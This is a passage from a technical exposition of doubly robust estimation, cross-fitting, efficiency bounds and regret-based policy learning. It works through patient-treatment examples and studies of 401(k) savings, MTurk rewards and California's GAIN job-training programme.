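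Theory gives little guidance on the best number of folds. Chernozhukov and colleagues found in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that four or five worked better than two, since more folds leave more data for fitting the models. Ahrens and colleagues suggest five or ten for most purposes and more for small samples. They used 15 folds to study how hospital admission affects medical spending among 404 people. Five random splits gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, a range equal to about 30% of the standard error. Larger differences between splits would suggest unstable models or poor overlap.

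Splitting cases into folds at random also assumes that the cases are independent. If a person appears in the log repeatedly, all of that person's records should go into the same fold. Otherwise the models can overfit to a person's records in some folds and then be used to score that person's records in another.

### How accurate the models must be

Sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 for a log of 10,000 cases. Suppose the estimated importance ratio and the outcome model each have a root mean squared error of 0.1. The product of these two errors is also 0.01, so the bias can be as large as the sampling error. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time.

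For valid intervals in large samples, the product of the two errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. If both errors shrink at the same rate, each must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 at $n=10{,}000$. The next table compares the product with the sampling error at three rates.

| Size of each model's error | Product at $n=10{,}000$ (sampling error 0.01) | Product at $n=1{,}000{,}000$ (sampling error 0.001) |
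|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/5}$ | 0.025 | 0.0040 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

In the first row, more data makes the intervals less reliable, because the bias grows from 2.5 to 4 times the sampling error.

One accurate model can make up for a poor one. If the importance ratio is off by 0.01 and the outcome model by 0.3, the product of the errors is 0.003, well below the sampling error at 10,000 cases. If the analyst knows the propensities, as when a website records them, the estimator reaches its best large-sample precision as long as the outcome model converges to the truth, however slowly.

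Cross-fitting also allows more complicated models. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning* illustrates this with regressions in which only a few of many candidate variables matter. Suppose $s_\mu$ variables matter for the outcome and $s_e$ for the propensity. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the condition with cross-fitting is that $s_\mu s_e$ be much smaller than $n$, whereas without sample splitting it is that $s_\mu^2+s_e^2$ be much smaller than $n$. With 10,000 cases, 300 variables for the outcome and 3 for the propensity, the product is 900 but the sum of squares is 90,009.

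Many machine-learning methods achieve the $n^{-1/4}$ rate if the true function has a suitable structure, such as dependence on few variables. Ahrens and colleagues stress that this is a strong assumption. No known method achieves the rate for a high-dimensional function without such structure, and random forests with common default settings may converge too slowly. Whether a better estimator could work with less accurate models depends on the general limits of estimation.

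### A simulation based on retirement savings

Ahrens and colleagues tested orthogonality and cross-fitting separately, using data on 9,915 households from a study of 401(k) plans, retirement savings accounts offered by American employers. The treatment was eligibility for a plan, and the outcome was net financial assets. The household characteristics included age, income, education, family size and home ownership.

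They fitted random forests to the real data and treated the fitted propensities and outcomes as the truth, which made the true average effect of eligibility about $6,889. This effect is the difference in value between a policy that makes everyone eligible and one that makes nobody eligible. They then repeatedly drew new eligibility and assets for the same households. Every estimator used random forests with the same settings, and the cross-fitted ones used ten folds. The table shows the results over 10,000 replications.

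| Score | Cross-fitting | Bias ($) | Standard deviation ($) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | yes | 47.3 | 627.4 | 0.945 |
| Doubly robust | no | 142.0 | 619.2 | 0.911 |
| Regression (direct method) | yes | 594.9 | 606.2 | 0.834 |
| Regression (direct method) | no | 644.0 | 604.7 | 0.815 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | yes | 756.4 | 841.7 | 0.851 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | no | 747.3 | 837.3 | 0.853 |

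Orthogonality accounts for most of the improvement. Cross-fitting hardly helps regression or weighting, whose biases remain close to one standard deviation, but it cuts the smaller bias of the doubly robust estimator by two thirds. It also corrects the standard errors. Without cross-fitting, the doubly robust intervals had low coverage mainly because their standard errors were too small. Using the estimator's actual standard deviation would have raised their coverage to 0.945.

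The comparison gives regression and weighting an advantage, because their intervals use the actual standard deviation across replications, which an analyst with one dataset would not know. But random forests generated the data, which may have made the task easier for estimators that also used random forests. The simulation also had no unrecorded causes.

### Learning the weights directly

The usual way to get the importance ratio is to estimate the propensity and divide by it, which magnifies errors in small propensities. An alternative is to estimate the ratio directly.

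It starts from the fact that the policy value is a linear function of the outcome model. For any function $g$ of the case and the action with a finite mean square,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,g(X,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[w(X,A)\,g(X,A)\big].$$

A function that turns such a linear quantity into a weighted average is called its Riesz representer, after a theorem in functional analysis that says when one exists. For a policy value it is the importance ratio. The mean squared error of a candidate $\alpha$ is $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[w\alpha]+\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. The last term does not depend on $\alpha$, and the identity above replaces the unknown $w$ in the middle term. The analyst can therefore find the ratio by minimising

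$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\alpha(X_i,A_i)^2-2\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\alpha(X_i,a)\Big],$$

which contains no propensities. In the patient example, a weight of $c$ for treated mild patients contributes $0.2c^2-2c$ per mild patient, because 20% of them received treatment and the target policy treats them all. This is smallest at $c=5$, the correct weight. For severe patients, $0.8c^2-2c$ is smallest at 1.25.

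Econometricians call this automatic debiasing, because the same procedure works for other quantities without a formula for the correction. For example, the correction for the effect of slightly raising a price involves the derivative of a probability density, which is hard to derive and estimate separately. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Neural Nets*, by Chernozhukov and colleagues, works out how fast neural networks learn the correction. RieszNet, also by Chernozhukov and colleagues, trains one network with shared layers to estimate both the representer and the outcome. *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) continues the work on such networks.

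*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) also gives stability as a reason to learn the representer directly when propensities are small. The stability comes from regularising the weights themselves, which keeps a few extreme values from dominating, but regularisation does not supply the missing outcomes of rarely treated patients. The theory still requires the true ratio to have a finite mean square, which fails if propensities are too often close to zero.

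### Different learners, different answers

Ahrens and colleagues warn that estimates can change greatly with the learner, the machine-learning method used for the nuisance functions. They reanalysed 258,352 tasks posted on MTurk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, to estimate how much a higher reward shortens the time it takes to fill a task, after accounting for the task's features and written description. They used the partially linear model, three-fold cross-fitting and 12 learners.

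The estimated coefficient ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Both extremes came from neural networks that explained under 2% of the out-of-sample variation in filling times. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 86% and gave coefficients between −0.04 and −0.06, so a 10% higher reward shortens filling time by roughly half a percent. A weighted combination of all 12 learners, with weights chosen for predictive accuracy, gave −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020.

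The estimates disagree less than their range suggests, because the two extreme ones had standard errors above 3 and all 12 of the 95% intervals include −0.05. But an analyst who tried only neural networks would have learned almost nothing about the effect, and one who looked only at the point estimates could have got its sign wrong.

Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of learner, comparing their out-of-sample errors (a by-product of cross-fitting), and being cautious if the resulting estimates differ widely. These checks can expose a bad learner, but they cannot confirm that a learner is accurate enough to meet the rate condition. That condition concerns the distance between the fitted function and the true one, while out-of-sample prediction error also includes the random variation in the outcomes.

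## The best accuracy any estimator can reach

When the outcome model and the propensities are accurate enough, the doubly robust estimator has negligible bias, and its sampling error is the smallest that the log and target policy allow, a minimum that statisticians can calculate. When they are less accurate, bias is the larger source of error, and the best possible accuracy depends on what the analyst assumes about the true propensities and outcomes.

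### The influence function

In a large log, the error of most estimators is close to an average with one term per case:

$$\hat V - V \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(X_i,A_i,Y_i).$$

The function $\varphi$ has mean zero, and statisticians call it the influence function because $\varphi(X_i,A_i,Y_i)/n$ is roughly how far case $i$ moves the estimate. The variance of the estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)/n$, so the most precise estimator is the one whose influence function has the smallest variance.

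For the doubly robust estimator, $\varphi$ is the doubly robust score with the true nuisance functions, minus $V$. The variance of $\varphi$ is the efficiency bound. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) describes this bound as the smallest variance of any regular estimator when the analyst assumes no particular form for the nuisance functions. The restriction to regular estimators excludes those that do well for one particular truth and badly for others close to it. For example, it excludes an estimator that always returns 0.70, which has zero variance but is correct only if the true value is 0.70.

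To see where the bound comes from, imagine an analyst who knows everything about the population except one number $t$, whose true value is 0. Let $s$ be the derivative of a case's log-probability with respect to $t$. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimator of $V$ has a variance of at least $(dV/dt)^2/(n\,\mathbb{E}[s^2])$. The policy value changes at the rate $dV/dt=\mathbb{E}[\varphi s]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

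$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\varphi s])^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}\le\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2],$$

with equality when $s$ is proportional to $\varphi$. So even this well-informed analyst can face a problem in which the variance is at least $\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)/n$. An analyst who knows less cannot expect to do better.

### The bound for a policy value

For a single decision per case, the efficiency bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,\mu(X,a)\Big)+\mathbb{E}\big[w(X,A)^2\,\sigma^2(X,A)\big],$$

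where $w$ is the importance ratio and $\sigma^2(x,a)$ is the variance of the outcome among cases of type $x$ that received action $a$. The variance of the expected outcome reflects chance in which cases entered the log. The weighted noise reflects chance in their outcomes, and it grows with the square of the importance ratio. Similar bounds exist for sequences of decisions and for preference data.

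In the patient example, the expected recovery rate under treatment is 0.9 for half of the patients and 0.5 for the rest, so its variance is 0.04. The variance $\sigma^2$ of a yes/no outcome is $\mu(1-\mu)$, or 0.09 for mild patients and 0.25 for severe ones. A treated patient has a squared ratio of $1/e^2$, and a share $e$ of each type receives treatment, so each type contributes $\sigma^2/e$. This is $0.09/0.2=0.45$ for mild patients and $0.25/0.8\approx0.31$ for severe ones, which average 0.38. Adding the variance of 0.04 gives a bound of about 0.42.

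| Method | Variance per patient | Standard error with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treat new patients and count recoveries | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Efficiency bound for the log | 0.42 | 0.021 |
| Doubly robust, known propensities, model predicting 0.6 for everyone | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| Inverse propensity weighting, known propensities | 2.07 | 0.046 |

Two thousand logged patients give about the same precision as a thousand newly treated ones if the analyst uses an efficient estimator. Weighting with known propensities needs nearly five times as many patients as an efficient estimator to reach the same precision.

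The outcome model accounts for the difference. With known propensities, a wrong model $\hat\mu$ causes no bias but adds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-e(X)}{e(X)}\big(\mu(X)-\hat\mu(X)\big)^2\right]$$

to the variance. Inverse propensity weighting is the special case in which the model predicts zero for everyone. Predicting 0.6 for everyone is also wrong, but it removes 89% of the excess variance.

No estimator can make up for poor overlap. If the doctors had treated only 2% of the mild patients, the bound would be 2.45, and the standard error from 1,000 patients could not fall below 0.049.

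### Known and estimated propensities

Jinyong Hahn proved in 1998 that knowing the propensities does not lower the bound for an average treatment effect, assuming unconfoundedness and overlap. The same holds for a policy value. The probability of a log entry is the product of three parts: the probability of the case, the propensity of the action, and the probability of the outcome given both. The policy value depends on the cases and the outcomes but not on the propensities. An analyst who learns that the doctors treated exactly 20% of mild patients must still estimate those patients' recovery rate from the same 100 treated people. (The average effect among treated patients is different, because the propensities determine who those patients are. Hahn found that knowing them does lower that bound.)

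Weighting by known propensities still prevents bias, but it can be less precise than weighting by estimated ones. Suppose the doctors happened to treat 110 of the 500 mild patients instead of 100, and 99 of them recovered. With the known propensity of 0.2, each recovery counts as 5, which makes 495 recoveries among 500 patients and an overall estimate of 0.745. With the share actually treated, 0.22, each recovery counts as about 4.55, which makes 450 recoveries and the correct overall estimate of 0.70.

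Keisuke Hirano, Guido Imbens and Geert Ridder proved in 2003 that this advantage is general. Inverse propensity weighting reaches the efficiency bound if the analyst estimates the propensities with a logistic regression that gains terms as the log grows. Their result assumes strong overlap and a very smooth propensity function, and it requires more smoothness as the number of characteristics rises.

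*Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) points out that an estimator can be efficient without being doubly robust. But the doubly robust score reaches the efficiency bound with any learners whose errors shrink fast enough. Weighting has no such guarantee, as its large bias in the retirement-savings simulation showed.

### When the models are black boxes

If the two models' errors shrink too slowly, the product of those errors dominates the doubly robust estimator's error. A better estimator might avoid this. In *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) studied the case where an analyst receives models fitted on a separate sample and knows only that the true functions lie within some average distance of the fitted ones. They call this setting structure-agnostic because the analyst does not assume that the true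 functions are smooth or depend on few variables.

An example shows why the product is hard to avoid. Suppose the fitted models give every patient a 50% chance of treatment and a 50% chance of recovery after it, and each estimate may be off by 0.1. Medical histories divide the patients into so many groups that no two patients in the log are in the same group. The table describes two populations that fit these facts. In population A, the analyst knows of no pattern in which groups have high rates and which have low ones.

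| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.6 in half of the groups, 0.4 in the others | 0.5 in all groups |
| Recovery rate if treated | 0.6 in the groups with propensity 0.6, 0.4 in the others | 0.52 in all groups |
| Share treated in the log | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recovery rate among treated patients in the log | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Value of treating everyone | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The analyst cannot tell the two populations apart if untreated patients fare equally well in both, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.01 in one of them. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.52 in both. The gap of 0.02 is the product of the two errors, $0.1\times0.1$, divided by the fitted propensity of 0.5. More data may not help, because the true rates could vary between even smaller groups.

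Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for the expected conditional covariance, which measures how strongly treatment and outcome move together among similar cases. If the two models have root mean squared errors $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_\mu$, then the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times

$$\varepsilon_e^2\,\varepsilon_\mu^2+\frac1n.$$

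The standard estimator, which multiplies treatment residuals by outcome residuals, matches this limit up to a constant. The proof assumes binary treatments and outcomes, uniformly distributed characteristics, and fitted values bounded away from 0 and 1.

The covariance is not a policy value, and the proof does not carry over directly. *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a different construction to prove the corresponding limit for average treatment effects. The result also covers effects averaged over only the patients a policy would treat, which give the policy's gain over treating nobody. The assumptions are similar, but both models' errors must also shrink to zero. The limit applies even if the models are accurate for every patient, not just on average, and even if the analyst knows exactly how patients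 fare without treatment. Bonvini and colleagues independently derived the limit for the value of treating everyone when the inverse propensity has the smaller error. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the theory to many other averages, including some for populations that differ from the logged one.

These are worst-case results, and an estimator that is optimal in the worst case can still be beaten. In *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026) revisited the three quantities that Balakrishnan and colleagues had studied. For two of them, neither of which is a treatment effect, they found an estimator that in large samples is essentially never worse than the standard one and is sometimes better. For the third, the expected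 conditional covariance, neither estimator was better in every case.

Liu and colleagues also describe tests, for average treatment effects, of whether the product of the errors is small enough for valid confidence intervals. A rejection is evidence that the models are too inaccurate, but a pass is not evidence that they are accurate enough, because no test can detect every failure without further assumptions.

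### Smoothness and treatment noise

Populations A and B look the same only because neighbouring groups can have unrelated rates. If similar patients have similar propensities and recovery rates, an analyst can compare pairs of similar patients to learn whether the two models' errors coincide. Higher-order estimators use such pairs to estimate part of the product bias and subtract it. Their guarantees depend on how smooth the true functions are, which an analyst rarely knows.

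The doubly robust estimator also benefits from smoothness, but it needs a lot of it. If both functions are equally smooth and the analyst estimates them as well as possible, the product condition holds when each has more than $d/2$ derivatives, where $d$ is the number of characteristics. With ten characteristics, that means more than five derivatives.

Bonvini and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves the propensity and outcome functions unrestricted and assumes smoothness only in certain regressions that use the two fitted models' predictions as explanatory variables. If the fitted inverse propensity and outcome model have errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the limit falls from $n^{-1/2}+\varepsilon\delta$ to $n^{-1/2}+\min(\varepsilon^2,\delta^2)$. With errors of 0.01 and 0.3, the model-error part falls from 0.003 to 0.0001, but with equal errors it does not change. Under further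 conditions, their new estimator reaches the lower limit and gives valid confidence intervals even if one of the two models does not converge to the true function.

Another exception depends on the distribution of the treatment noise, which is the part of the treatment that the characteristics do not predict. In *It's Hard to Be Normal*, Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) studied the partially linear model, which has a constant treatment effect. They proved that if the treatment is yes/no or the noise is normally distributed, no structure-agnostic estimator has a better rate than double machine learning, apart from a logarithmic factor in some normal cases. For normal noise, this is true even if the analyst knows the noise distribution exactly.

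Other noise distributions allow faster rates if the noise is independent of the characteristics. Jin and colleagues constructed estimators that use cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the variance are zero. If both models have error $\varepsilon$ and the noise has a non-zero cumulant of order $r+1$, the estimate's error is of order $\varepsilon^r+n^{-1/2}$, compared with $\varepsilon^2+n^{-1/2}$ for double machine learning. A non-zero fourth cumulant therefore reduces the model-error part from about 0.01 to 0.001 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. This could help with prices or doses, but not with a choice between treating and not treating.

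### Using more than the fitted predictions

The structure-agnostic limits also assume that the analyst has only the fitted models. But an analyst who trains a neural network also knows the learner's class, meaning the set of functions the network could have fitted. Gu (2025) asked in *Open Problem* whether double machine learning remains optimal in that case, and three papers from 2026 show that it does not.

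They divide a model's error into two parts. Approximation error, $a$, is the distance from the true function to the closest function in the class. Stochastic error, $s$, comes from choosing within the class using limited data. For double machine learning in the partially linear model, the model-error part of the guarantee is

$$(a_\mu+s_\mu)(a_e+s_e),$$

where the subscripts refer to the outcome and treatment models. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, reduced this to $a_\mu+s_\mu^2$ for treatments that no available model can predict consistently. Gu (2026), in *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation*, then obtained $a_\mu a_e+s^2$ when both models use the same class, and proved that no estimator can improve on this rate. With $a_\mu=0.01$, $a_e=0.3$ and $s=0.05$, and ignoring constants,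 the model-error part falls from 0.021 to 0.0055.

Double machine learning weights each outcome residual by the treatment residual. When the outcome function is the easier one to approximate, Gu's new estimator adjusts these weights slightly so that the weighted average of the difference between any two functions in the class is close to zero. The gap between the fitted outcome model and the best one in the class is one such difference, so most of the fitted model's stochastic error cancels.

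Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, settled the case of two different classes. The smallest possible model-error part is of order

$$a_\mu a_e+\min\{a_e s_\mu+s_e^2,\;a_\mu s_e+s_\mu^2\}.$$

They assume bounded variables, uniformly distributed characteristics and treatments that the characteristics do not fully determine. Gu's approach extends to average treatment effects, but the exact limit for policy values with two separate learners is still unknown.

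These results also affect which learner an analyst should prefer, because approximation error harms the estimate more than stochastic error of the same size. The best model for estimating an effect can therefore be more flexible than the best model for prediction, so choosing learners by out-of-sample accuracy, as Ahrens and colleagues recommend, may not give the most accurate estimate with the new methods. But Gu's estimator requires the analyst to know which function is harder to approximate, and its tuning depends on the sizes of the errors. Hu and Simchi-Levi say that choosing between learners from the data without knowing those sizes is an open problem.

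## Choosing a policy with doubly robust scores

The estimators described so far evaluate a policy that the analyst picked in advance. When the analyst instead picks the policy with the highest estimate in a class, the choice depends partly on luck. If 1,000 equally good policies had estimates with independent errors and a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate would on average be about 0.065 too high.

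Choosing a policy also requires outcomes for untreated patients. Suppose 380 of the 400 untreated mild patients recovered (95%), as did 30 of the 100 untreated severe patients (30%). Treatment then lowers the recovery rate for mild patients by 5 percentage points and raises the rate for severe patients by 20 points.

| Policy | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only severe patients | 0.725 | 0 |
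| Treat everyone | 0.700 | 0.025 |
| Treat no one | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| Treat only mild patients | 0.600 | 0.125 |

Regret depends on the policy class. If staff cannot assess severity, the class contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", and treating everyone has zero regret. A small regret therefore means the analyst chose well from the class, even if every policy in it is poor.

### Regret as a standard for treatment choice

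*Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) studied a planner who wants to maximise average welfare using data from a randomised experiment. A planner who knew how people respond would use every observed characteristic to choose treatments. But with a limited sample, finer groups contain fewer people, so their averages are noisier. The 2003 working paper of the same title calculated bounds on the regret of rules that give each group the treatment with the better sample average. It concluded that planners usually made too little use of people's characteristics.

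Manski judged a procedure by its maximum regret, which is its average regret over repeated samples in the population where it does worst. Suppose a planner chooses between treating everyone and treating no one based on an estimated effect with standard error $s$. If the planner treats everyone whenever the estimate is positive, the average regret is the size of the true effect times the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. This is $0.05s$ for a true effect of $0.1s$, because a mistake does little harm, and $0.004s$ for an effect of $3s$, because a mistake is rare. The maximum is about $0.17s$, at an effect of about $0.75s$.

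A planner who treats only if the estimate is significantly positive at the usual 5% level has a maximum regret of about $1.03s$, six times as high. Significance tests limit the risk of treating people for no benefit, but they don't account for the harm of withholding a treatment that works.

Opocher interprets maximum regret as the most that a policymaker might have to pay, on average, to compensate people for wrong assignments. He also points out that the guarantee covers the procedure, not the recommendation from one particular sample, and that the worst-case population is sometimes implausible. A Bayesian planner would average regret over populations instead of using the worst case, but would need to specify how probable each population is.

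### The complexity of a policy class

The more varied the policies in a class, the more likely it is that one of them scores well by chance. The usual measure of this variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number $d$ such that, for some set of $d$ cases, the class contains a policy for each of the $2^d$ possible assignments of treatment or no treatment.

For example, suppose each policy in the class treats everyone older than some cutoff. For any one person, some policies treat them and others don't, but no policy treats the younger of two people and not the older, so the VC dimension is 1. If the class also includes policies that treat everyone younger than a cutoff, it can treat both, either or neither of two people of different ages. The dimension is then 2, because no policy treats the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in between.

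Athey and Wager give the dimensions of several common policy classes, and *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) does the same for neural networks.

| Policy class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear rules with $p$ characteristics | $p+1$ |
| Decision trees of depth $L$ with $p$ characteristics | at most of order $2^L\log p$, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors |
| Neural networks (ReLU) with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers | at most of order $WL\log W$ |
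| Rules with a cutoff for one characteristic that rises with another | infinite |

A rule in the last class might treat patients whose blood pressure exceeds a limit that rises with age. Among patients whose blood pressure also rises with age, the limit can pass just above one patient and just below the next, so the class can produce any pattern of treatment decisions. Learning such a rule reliably requires further assumptions about the patients.

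Budget limits and restrictions on how often a policy treats particular groups remove policies from the class. They therefore cannot raise its VC dimension.

### Empirical welfare maximisation

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, proposed choosing the policy in the class with the highest weighted average outcome, a method they called empirical welfare maximisation. For a policy $\pi(x)$ that equals 1 for people it treats and 0 for others, the rule is

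$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i,$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy class. This is inverse propensity weighting, applied to every policy in the class at once.

They proved that if the analyst knows the propensities and the policy class has finite VC dimension, maximum regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, and that no method can improve on this rate. Choosing from a restricted class requires only average effects over the groups that its policies treat, so the analyst does not need an accurate model of how the treatment effect varies from person to person. Such a model might converge much more slowly.

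With unknown propensities, the guarantee depends on how quickly the analyst can estimate them, and regret generally shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

### One effect score per case

Athey and Wager replaced the weighted outcomes with doubly robust scores. Dudík and colleagues had already used such scores for learning, but without a limit on regret. For each case and each action $a$, let $\hat\Gamma_i(a)$ be the cross-fitted doubly robust score for a policy that gives everyone action $a$. The difference $\hat D_i=\hat\Gamma_i(1)-\hat\Gamma_i(0)$ is an effect score, whose average estimates the average treatment effect. The chosen policy is

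$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\pi(X_i)-1\big)\hat D_i.$$

The factor $2\pi(X_i)-1$ is $+1$ if the policy treats case $i$ and $-1$ if it does not. The sum therefore estimates the policy's value minus the value of the opposite policy, which treats only the cases the policy leaves untreated. These two values add up to the same total for every policy, so the policy with the highest value also has the largest difference.

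The analyst computes the scores once and can then use them to search any policy class. Here are the effect scores in the patient example, computed with the correct propensities and the inaccurate outcome model that predicts 0.6 for everyone, treated or not.

| | Treated, recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, not recovered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
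| Mild: score | 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Mild: patients | 90 | 10 | 380 | 20 | |
| Severe: score | 0.5 | −0.75 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| Severe: patients | 200 | 200 | 30 | 70 | |

A patient's score is no guide to whether that patient should be treated. A mild patient who was treated and recovered has a score of 2.0, although treatment harms mild patients on average. The group averages are correct, however, and give an objective of 0.125 for treating only severe patients and 0.075 for treating everyone.

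The search is equivalent to weighted classification, a standard machine-learning problem. Each case gets the label "treat" if its score is positive and "do not treat" if it is negative, and the size of the score is the case's weight. A case contributes $+|\hat D_i|$ to a policy's total when the policy agrees with the label and $-|\hat D_i|$ when it disagrees, so the best policy has the smallest total weight of disagreements. Among mild patients, the "treat" labels have a total weight of 195 and the "do not treat" labels 220. Among severe patients, the totals are 310 and 210. Treating only severe patients therefore leaves the least weight misclassified, $195+210=405$ out of 935.

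### Small errors for every policy at once

Write $G(\pi)$ for the true value of the objective and $\hat G(\pi)$ for its estimate. Suppose that the estimate is within $b$ of the truth for every policy in the class, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Then

$$G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat G(\hat\pi)-b\;\ge\;\hat G(\pi^*)-b\;\ge\;G(\pi^*)-2b.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. Differences in $G$ are twice the differences in policy value, so the regret is at most $b$. It therefore remains to show that the largest error over the whole class is small. Accuracy for each policy separately would not be enough, as the example of 1,000 equally good policies showed.

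Athey and Wager first assume that the true propensities and outcome averages are known, so that the only error is sampling noise. To measure how much a policy class can fit this noise, they give each score a random sign and ask how large the best policy in the class can make the objective. A class that can make it large can also fit chance patterns in real data. A class may contain infinitely many policies, but many of them treat almost the same people. *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Observational Data"* (Athey and Wager, 2021) therefore relates the VC dimension to the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class, where the distance between two policies is the share of cases on which they disagree. The resulting noise is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$.

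The real analyst has only estimated models, which add another error. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the error in the outcome model and $\Delta w$ the error in the weights on the residuals. With doubly robust scores, the first-order effects of these errors average to zero among patients of each type. They therefore also average to zero over any group that a policy might treat. What remains is the product, and for every policy

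$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\Delta w\,\Delta\mu\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E[(\Delta w)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[(\Delta\mu)^2]}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\pi$, because the factor $2\pi(X)-1$ only changes signs. So if the product of the two models' errors is small enough to evaluate one policy, it is small enough to evaluate all of them. Cross-fitting keeps the remaining noise small, provided that the policy class's VC dimension does not grow too fast with the sample size.

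Other estimators can be accurate for one policy but inaccurate for another. Suppose a direct method overstates the effect by 0.1 for mild patients and understates it by 0.1 for severe ones. The errors cancel when estimating the gain from treating everyone rather than no one, but not when estimating the gain from treating only severe patients. Weighting by suitably estimated propensities can reach the efficiency bound for a single policy, but Athey and Wager say it is "far from obvious" that this accuracy would extend to a whole class of policies.

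Their last step sharpens the result by using the fact that good policies are easier to evaluate than bad ones, because the variance of the imaginary analyst's estimate is $\big(\mathbb E[D^2]-G(\pi)^2\big)/n$, where $D$ is the effect score with the true models. A rough version of the argument first shows that the chosen policy almost certainly has low regret. Repeating the argument for low-regret policies alone then gives a regret bound that depends on the variance for the best policy.

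### The regret rate and its limits

Under strong overlap and the usual condition on the product of the errors, average regret in large samples is at most about

$$60\,\sqrt{\frac{S^*\,\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)}{n}},$$

where $S^*$ is the variance of one case's contribution to the objective under the best policy. (The full formula has an extra factor that equals 1 unless the outcomes contain very little noise.) Four times as much data halves the limit, and a class with four times the VC dimension needs four times as much data for the same limit.

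Athey and Wager also proved that no method can do much better in general. For any class with a finite VC dimension, they constructed populations in which every method has an average regret of at least $0.33\sqrt{S\,\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$, where $S$ is the value that $S^*$ approaches in those populations. The treatment effects in these populations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. As in the single choice between treating everyone and no one, regret is highest when effects are about as large as the sampling error. When effects stay large as the sample grows, it soon becomes clear whom to treat, and regret can fall faster.

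The two limits match in their dependence on $n$, the VC dimension and the noise, but their constants differ by a factor of about 180. The upper limit is too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. In the job-training data below, $\sqrt{S^*/n}$ is about \$26 of quarterly income, so even a class with a VC dimension of 1 has an upper limit of about \$1,560. That is more than the average quarterly income without the programme, which ranged from \$640 to \$1,040 across counties.

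Doubly robust scores have an advantage over weighting because their limit depends on the noise. Kitagawa and Tetenov's limit for weighting has $M/\eta$ in place of $\sqrt{S^*}$, where $M$ is the largest possible outcome and $\eta$ the smallest propensity. In the patient example, $M/\eta$ is $1/0.2=5$, while $\sqrt{S^*}$ is about 1. Athey and Wager's techniques reduce the weighting figure to about 2.1, but it still depends on the size of the outcomes, not just on how far they vary around the prediction. However, Kitagawa and Tetenov's limit holds for samples of any size, whereas Athey and Wager's is a large-sample result.

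### Job training in California

California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) programme, which began in 1986, gave welfare recipients education and help finding work. A randomised study between 1988 and 1993 gave some registrants immediate access and made others wait until 1993. Researchers followed both groups for nine years.

Athey and Wager used data on 19,170 people from four counties, with 28 characteristics such as education and earnings in each of the ten quarters before the study. The outcome was average quarterly income over the nine years. Each county had run its own experiment, with between 50% and 86% of participants in the programme, and incomes also differed between counties. Pooling the data without recording the county therefore created an observational study. The analysts could still find the true propensities from the county records.

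| Estimate of the average effect | Dollars per quarter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average income | 208 | 28 |
| Doubly robust, propensities estimated from the 28 characteristics | 141 | 26 |
| Doubly robust, true county propensities | 146 | 28 |

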